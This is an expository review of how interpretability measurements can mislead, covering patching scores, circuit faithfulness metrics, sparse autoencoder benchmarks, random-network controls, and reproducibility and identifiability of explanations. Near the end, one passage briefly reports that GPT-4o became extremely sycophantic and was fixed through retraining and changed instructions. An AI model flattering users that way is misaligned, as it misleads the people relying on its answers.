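Zhang and Nanda missed a negative head when they measured probability after the name swap, because probability can't fall below 0. The swap had already reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. Random noise left the probability at 0.13, so it had more room to fall. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to 0.0005 and they detected neither negative head with it, but they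 could still detect both with the logit difference.

For another group of heads, the three name movers, the choice of which token to corrupt mattered more than the choice of score. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second "John". When they instead corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every combination of score and corruption method found all three.

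The score also affected where GPT-2 XL appeared to recall facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues proposed that language models retrieve a fact in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of its subject (such as "The Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With random noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, the only case in which the middle tokens had the larger effect.

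Part of the gap may come from how softmax turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the logit difference is −3 after corruption, and patching one token raises it by 1 while patching another raises it by 3. In a choice between two answers, the probability rises by 0.07 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. An effect three times as large in logits is therefore more than six times as large in probability, which makes the strongest location stand out.

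The evidence for the middle layers depended more on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with random noise, but the peak was not prominent when they swapped subjects, whichever of the two scores they used. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Researchers also need an output score to judge a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues tested theirs by ablating everything outside it and calculating

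logit difference recovered = circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference

Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average. It also fell when they ablated the circuit's heads at every token instead of keeping them intact at the tokens where Wang and colleagues found them active. Depending on the combination of methods, scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent.

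The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues got much higher figures when they divided for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 98 percent, while dividing first gives 75 and 1,000 percent, which average 538 percent. When division comes first, prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate the result, and a few real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied a lot among the more typical prompts, so an average near 100 percent doesn't show that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on each one.

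Miller and colleagues mostly varied the ablation and kept the score that each circuit's discoverers had used, but the choice of score can matter too. Lasy and colleagues scale a circuit's score like a patching effect, with 0 for the full model on corrupted prompts and 1 for the full model on clean ones, and look for the smallest circuit that reaches 85 percent. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the logit difference is 3.25 for the circuit, 4 for the full model on the clean prompt and −1 for the full model on the corrupted one. The circuit's faithfulness is then 85 percent by logit difference, 97 percent by probability and 98 percent by loss. A researcher using probability or loss could therefore remove more of the circuit before it fell below 85 percent.

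Some of this variation reflects how researchers define the task, not error. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection is part of the mechanism depends on whether the researcher counts tracking position as part of the task.

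### Different circuits that do the same job

Comparing two circuits can also mislead researchers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models copy rare and common words with different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which a five-word passage recurs. Each model had to predict the word that followed the passage the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture of all four, and extracted three circuits for each condition in each model. The extraction algorithm, ACDC, removes a connection if, without it, the KL divergence from the full model stays below a threshold.

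The 75 circuits gave only weak evidence of specialisation. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands, but the difference was just 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Repeated runs on the same band also disagreed a great deal. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three runs.

To test whether the differences affected behaviour, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found for only one band. The added connections improved the other conditions, on average, by 81 to 97 percent as much as they improved that band, whereas specialised connections should help mainly on their own band. The test can detect specialisation, because the same procedure found it in six small transformers that used different components for two rules. It could still have missed very small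 advantages, or specialisation at particular tokens or inside a component.

This result weakens Sun's inference from addition problems in Gemma 2 2B, where different rankings of connections seemed to indicate different circuits. Different lists of connections are weak evidence of different mechanisms until a researcher has tested each circuit on the other's inputs.

A circuit's accuracy also depends on whether researchers test individual connections or whole components. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections shared by all conditions intact in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12 percent. It was 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection from any component that contributed at least one shared connection. They call this increase inflation, which is fair if the claim concerns particular connections. If a researcher claims only that certain heads and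 MLPs are sufficient, keeping all their outgoing connections is a reasonable test.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also attribute the remaining advantage on a circuit's own band to their ablation method, which replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. The results for Pythia-1B make this explanation uncertain. The table gives the gain in accuracy from adding band-specific connections.

| Ablation method | Gain on the same band | Average gain on other bands |
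|---|---|---|
| Activations from a corrupted prompt | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Zeros | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average activations | 0.427 | 0.358 |

With zeros, the advantage disappears, but so does almost all of the gain, which leaves too little to compare. With averages, the advantage is larger than in the original test but isn't statistically significant. The finding that most of the gain carries over to other bands is much better supported than the claim that none of it is specialised.

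The same experiments show why KL divergence and accuracy aren't interchangeable. The KL divergence was 0.24 for a circuit in the smallest model and 0.50 for one in the largest, so the smallest model's circuit matched its own model's output more closely. Yet the smallest model's circuits were right only 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 88 percent for the largest model's. The smallest model often fails at the task, so a circuit that faithfully reproduces its output will often fail too.

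### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

The standard output score for a sparse autoencoder is loss recovered, the share of an ablation's damage that the rebuilt activations undo:

loss recovered = (L(ablated) − L(rebuilt)) ÷ (L(ablated) − L(original))

Each L is the model's average cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, ablates activations by replacing them with zeros.

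If the original loss is 2.5 and the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.7, perplexity has risen by 22 percent. The table shows how the score depends on the ablation.

| What replaces the activations in the ablation | Loss after ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 12 | 98% |
| Their average over many texts | 5 | 92% |
| Activations from a similar text | 3 | 60% |

The reconstruction is the same in all three rows. The first baseline makes it look best because zeros also remove constant values that the model needs, such as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. In this example, replacing every activation with its average would recover 74 percent of the loss relative to zeros, even though the average contains no information about the current text.

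A high score can also hide the absence of a rare feature. Suppose the autoencoder drops a feature that matters for one token in a thousand, raising the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average loss rises by 0.003, which lowers loss recovered by only 0.03 percentage points when the baseline is 12. If a researcher needs that feature to explain a particular behaviour, the autoencoder is useless for that purpose.

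Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could, in theory, assign a separate one to each possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature at a time but explain nothing. They therefore treat reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

### Reconstruction scores and task scores

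Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. The type that recovered the most loss was often not the best at other tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered less loss than two simpler types with similar sparsity. But over the usual range of sparsity, they did best on five of the eight tests, including tests of feature absorption and of whether researchers can change one fact about a city without changing others.

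A similar conflict appeared as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Loss recovered generally improved for every type of autoencoder, but feature absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. Scores for spurious correlation removal (SCR) also got worse for most other types. To measure SCR, researchers train a probe on data in which two properties always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. They then remove the features most associated with gender and check whether the probe gets better at identifying the profession.

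Task scores can also be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these tests and found two of them, SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), unsuitable for judging autoencoders. TPP checks whether removing the features for one category harms only the probe for that category. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained. TPP was also noisy at some settings. With 50 features removed, the same autoencoder averaged 0.094 over five runs, and two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

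Chanin then trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. No task score separated autoencoders as clearly as the mean squared error between original and rebuilt activations. The most reliable task score came from a test that trains probes on a few features at a time, using 113 datasets instead of the original version's five.

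Chanin regards the decline during training as a clear sign that the score is faulty. The score probably is at fault, because a barely trained autoencoder is unlikely to separate concepts better than a fully trained one. Part of the decline could still be real, since longer training might spread a concept over more features, and removing a fixed number of them would then have less effect.

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders because two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. The conflict between reconstruction and other goals remains, because it also appears in the absorption test, which Chanin did not audit. Mean squared error can separate two autoencoders very consistently without being a good measure of whether their features are meaningful.

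### The case for loss

Unlike any collection of tasks, loss-based scores don't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled tests cover a small part of what a language model represents and examine only a fraction of each autoencoder's features. Loss on varied text depends on everything the model uses to predict that text, including things nobody has thought to test. A large rise in loss is therefore good evidence that a reconstruction or circuit has left out something the model needs, even if it does well on every chosen task.

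The weaknesses are partly due to how results are reported. The rise of 0.2 nats in the example above doesn't depend on a baseline and is easier to compare between studies than a figure of 98 percent. Researchers can also list the tokens on which the loss rose most, which would reveal a rare feature that the average hides.

Increases in loss on some tokens can also cancel out decreases on others in the average, as can happen with signed patching effects. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative for any token. It also doesn't require choosing a task, which makes it the better score for testing whether a replacement preserves the model's behaviour across ordinary text.

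## How can a measurement be checked against real structure?

Many scores in interpretability research are high when an explanation sounds plausible or preserves a model's output. To check whether a measurement tracks structure inside the model, researchers need tests that a measurement unrelated to that structure would fail. The easiest test is to compare a trained network with a random one. Predicting what a model will do on kinds of input that nobody has tried is among the hardest.

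### Random networks

A randomly initialised network has the same architecture as a trained one but has learned nothing. If a measurement gives the same result for both, that result isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and compared the maps before and after. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3) reverses which input appears more important. A map that stays the same after such a change can't be describing the weights. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels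 with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which alter gradients during the backward pass, did not depend on what the network had learned. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights.

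*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, even a random network's map may highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. To avoid this, the paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to identify each. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test. A method can therefore fail a randomisation test because of the inputs. Passing is also weak evidence, because even the total size of a network's weights would change when they are randomised, though it doesn't explain any of the network's decisions.

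Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. They scored the features mainly by fuzzing, which tests a feature's written explanation by having a language model judge whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

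In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. Their embeddings still give a word the same vector each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "the", which a language model can easily describe. More generally, suppose an input combines a few features, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features in new directions. The autoencoder may be finding real structure that comes from the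 text, not from training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured entropy, or how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 2.08 nats. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. The test therefore shows that a high average score is not enough to conclude that autoencoders find learned features, though they may still do so.

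### Random feature directions and unread explanations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In the frozen-encoder version, they fixed the directions that determine which inputs activate each feature. A "soft-frozen" decoder could change its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for two types of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

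| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.70 | within 0.07 of trained | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard scores can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. Their claim that the baselines match full training depends heavily on the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds and had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that point. The best of 73,728 uniformly random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with that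 feature.

The fully frozen decoder is a better control, although its encoder still learned. It did much worse at reconstruction and at changing facts, so those scores detect some learning in the decoder. But it matched full training at identifying concepts. That test selects one feature for each concept from tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features will match a concept by chance.

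Researchers can also test an explanation score by checking whether a rule that ignores the explanation scores as well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a preprint, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site had trimmed most of the positive examples to center on the token where the feature was most active. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

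The site had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its software. If the marks on the negative examples were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not significantly better than the language models. But another rule used only the number of marks, so their placement did not affect its score of 0.969. Chen found little sign that the language models used the position shortcut, though only 16 examples per model could have revealed it. The shortcuts still make it hard to know what a good score means. A comparison with shuffled explanations is more informative. In a related test on passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it was given another feature's.

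### Networks with a known answer

Random controls show that a method can score well without finding learned structure. To measure how much of the real structure a method finds, researchers need a case where they already know that structure.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 coordinates and contained, on average, 20 of 3,200 possible features. They trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of features and average sparsity. One type, TopK, allows a fixed number of active features per example. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all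 the recovered features were common ones.

The autoencoders had the same reconstruction score but recovered very different numbers of features, which is stronger evidence against using reconstruction to test features than the frozen decoder provides. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features, recovered three. TopK's result shows that the data contained the information needed to find the features. It is less certain how far this applies to language models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another. Heap and colleagues found near-perfect recovery in an easier artificial problem when they chose the right sparsity penalty and gave the autoencoder enough features.

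InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a collection of small transformers with known circuits, each trained to carry out a specified algorithm with specified components. During training, the researchers replaced a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and trained the network to change its output as the algorithm required. They also trained components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. Anyone testing a circuit-finding method on these models can count the components it misses and the ones it includes by mistake.

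A method that fails on such a network is unlikely to be reliable on a natural one, unless the constructed network has an unusual property the method wasn't designed for. Success is weaker evidence because InterpBench trains components outside the circuit to do nothing, which removes a major difficulty of natural models, where backup heads and other components partly repeat one another's work. The activations may also be unusually tidy, because each component is trained to carry exactly the variable the algorithm assigns to it. A method could therefore recover every InterpBench circuit and still miss half of a redundant circuit in GPT-2 small.

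### A shared benchmark

Nobody knows the complete internal structure of an ordinary language model, so researchers compare methods by testing what each method's proposed structure does. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), sets up two such comparisons across four tasks and five models.

The first concerns circuits. A method ranks a model's components or connections, and researchers use the ranking to build circuits of different sizes and plot each circuit's faithfulness against its size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the score as the area under this curve. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 with 10 percent of the connections, 0.9 with 50 percent and 1 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.855. If another method reaches only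 0.2 with 10 percent but is otherwise the same, its area is 0.705. The area is larger for methods that rank the important connections near the top, and it doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff.

Attribution methods, including gradient-based estimates such as attribution patching, did best on this track along with mask optimisation, in which researchers train a set of numbers that determine how much of each connection to keep. The results show that gradients can rank connections well even though their estimates of individual effects are often wrong. But a high area doesn't prove that a circuit is the mechanism, because the benchmark measures faithfulness by ablation and so has the same ambiguities as that test.

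The other track is about finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether a column in an addition problem produces a carry. Researchers use a method to identify a likely location and a way to separate the variable from everything else in the activation. They then copy the variable's value from a run with a carry into one without, and check whether the answer changes as it would with a carry.

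Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. It uses labelled examples to learn directions that produce the expected change when swapped between runs. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, which are the original coordinates of the activation.

DAS has an advantage because its training resembles the test. Its success shows that researchers can find an effective set of directions when they already know the variable. That is useful for testing a hypothesis but less so for discovering one. The autoencoder result is more surprising, because the features are meant to separate concepts that single neurons mix together. Like Kantamneni and colleagues' results with probes, it is a reason not to use these features by default, though one variable could be spread across several of them.

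Later entries improved on both tracks, according to the shared task's findings. For circuits, combining several methods and removing components with unstable contributions helped. For variables, the largest gains came from methods that transform the activations nonlinearly.

The nonlinear results need an extra control. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues which suggests that tests of this kind can become too permissive to be informative. A flexible enough transformation might make almost any set of activations appear to follow the proposed algorithm. Researchers could check this by fitting the same transformation to a random network or to a deliberately wrong algorithm. If it succeeds there as well, the match reflects the transformation's flexibility more than the model's structure.

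### Stability across samples and settings

If a measurement describes a property of the model, it should give a similar answer when researchers repeat it with a different random sample. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for automated explanation scores. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open model, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

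ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance is 0.01 between features and 0.03 between repeated scores for the same feature, the ICC is 0.25. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives Pythia-160M's results on four scores. Simulation compares predicted activations with real ones token by token. Detection tests whether the explanation helps a model recognise texts that activate the feature, and purity measures whether high activations occur only for the described concept.

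| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A low ICC across text sources need not be an error, because a feature for computer code may be active on GitHub and inactive on Wikipedia. That explanation does not apply to random samples from the same source. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one such sample overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance, so selecting features by these scores depends partly on which sample was drawn.

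van der Ben and colleagues also estimated that these choices together account for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder does. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59 percent and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. They infer that researchers can't reliably compare autoencoder types using one set of texts and one random sample.

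That inference is too broad. If random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are independent across 250 features, the standard error of the average is only about 0.013. Two averages can therefore differ reliably even when the scores of single features are mostly noise. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of choices that affect all features together, such as the source of the texts. Pythia-160M's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on that source. The study is strong evidence against choosing individual features from one sample and against comparing averages across papers with different procedures, but weaker evidence against comparing two autoencoders under identical conditions.

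Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several random samples to detect the problem. They treat the scores as usable if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the best features overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. They present this as a minimum because a score can be stable and wrong. For example, scoring features by the length of their names would give the same result for every sample.

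Circuits need the same check. Méloux and colleagues, who found EAP-IG's results unstable, argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Lan and colleagues explain that, on this view, a circuit should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with specific alternatives.

### When several circuits pass the same test

More data can reduce random error, but it can't always show which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is a basic problem for mechanistic explanations, because several circuits or algorithms can match the same behaviour equally well. Statisticians call such an explanation non-identifiable.

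Suppose components A and B each send a signal of 1 whenever the right answer is "Mary", and a later layer outputs "Mary" if the total is at least 1. If a researcher ablates either component and keeps the other, the model still gives every answer correctly. Each one-component circuit therefore has perfect faithfulness and contains nothing unnecessary. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show that each circuit is missing a component, because A and B agree on all of them. To show that, the researcher would have to ablate both components or find prompts on which only one is active.

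Researchers can also agree on the components but disagree about the algorithm. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, one of them *A Toy Model of Universality*, that proposed competing explanations for the same mechanism. Both seemed credible until a third paper found that each was partly right and that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. The dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms followed a similar course.

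Under non-identifiability, some explanations are still better than others, but researchers can reject only the alternatives that their experiments rule out. In the example above, a researcher who has kept only A can say that A is sufficient, but not that the model computes the answer with A alone. To choose between two explanations, researchers should look for an input or intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

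### The 2026 scorecard

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a choice in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. One of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it could represent "male". Both explanations fit the training texts, but a sentence about a female doctor can distinguish them.

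Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if it holds across repeated runs and changes in the data. It is predictive if it says in advance what a model will do under new conditions. They graded four families of methods on these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
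|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their output on concepts that experts have chosen and labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. No method meets all three standards, and attention meets none of them.

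Of the reasons for the grades, the case against the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders is the best supported. Features change with the random seed and the training data, and Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also question causal claims about features more generally, because changing one feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but fails on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing a different feature.

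Their case against attention is much weaker. It rests mainly on Leavitt and Morcos's earlier argument that heatmaps often help researchers form intuitions without producing a refutable claim. That is a fair criticism of how people use many heatmaps, but attention patterns can support refutable claims. For example, a test on repeated random tokens can easily refute a false claim that a particular head is an induction head. Attention can also support predictions, such as AT2's estimates of token influence.

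Lee and colleagues also don't explain why they give probing a "yes" for reproducibility. A researcher who retrains a probe on the same data will probably get similar accuracy, but the probe may find a different direction or fail on a new dataset. The grades would be more useful if they applied to specific claims. "This probe detects Spanish in news articles" and "the model uses this direction to choose its language" both come from probing but need very different evidence.

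Prediction is the strongest of the three standards because it tests the explanation on cases that didn't shape it. Barez and colleagues propose a test that could apply this standard, in which people guess a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. For an explanation of a mechanism, the most informative cases are those where its prediction differs from a simpler guess. If a circuit predicts only that GPT-2 small will usually name the right person, anyone who has seen the model's accuracy could predict the same.

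### Usefulness as a standard

Some researchers judge a method by what people can do with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this pragmatic approach in 2025, after simple linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests in its own tests. On this view, researchers should choose a measurable task that stands in for the problem they care about, start with the simplest method that might work, and use a more complicated one only if it does better. Barez and colleagues distinguish this approach from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely.

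The pragmatic case is strong partly because it is harder to pass a practical test with only a plausible story. A monitor either catches harmful requests or misses them, and its results can be compared directly with those of simple alternatives. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a related example from safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, developers found the problem by observing its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations contributed. Potts says that if he had to assess a model's risks, he would for now rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour.

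But Potts also defends understanding as a goal. He compares AI researchers who see no need for theory with epidemiologists who see no need for genetics, and argues that deep theories eventually lead to new techniques and products, though nobody can know in advance which theories will. He points out that the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of later models, which would have been hard to foresee from a task chosen beforehand. Potts would invest in interpretability over the long term for this reason, and because he expects behavioural tests to become less adequate as the stakes rise. He also wants researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, so his position overlaps with the pragmatic one.

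The disagreement is mostly about how to spend research time, which is a separate question from whether a measurement tracks internal structure. Judging structure by usefulness can lead to errors in both directions. An autoencoder with random feature directions achieved most of a trained one's score at changing facts, so a method can be useful even if its directions don't match the model's own. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition has little practical use, but their ablations strongly support it. Researchers who want to count success on a practical task as evidence about structure should repeat the task with random directions or shuffled labels and show that the success largely disappears.
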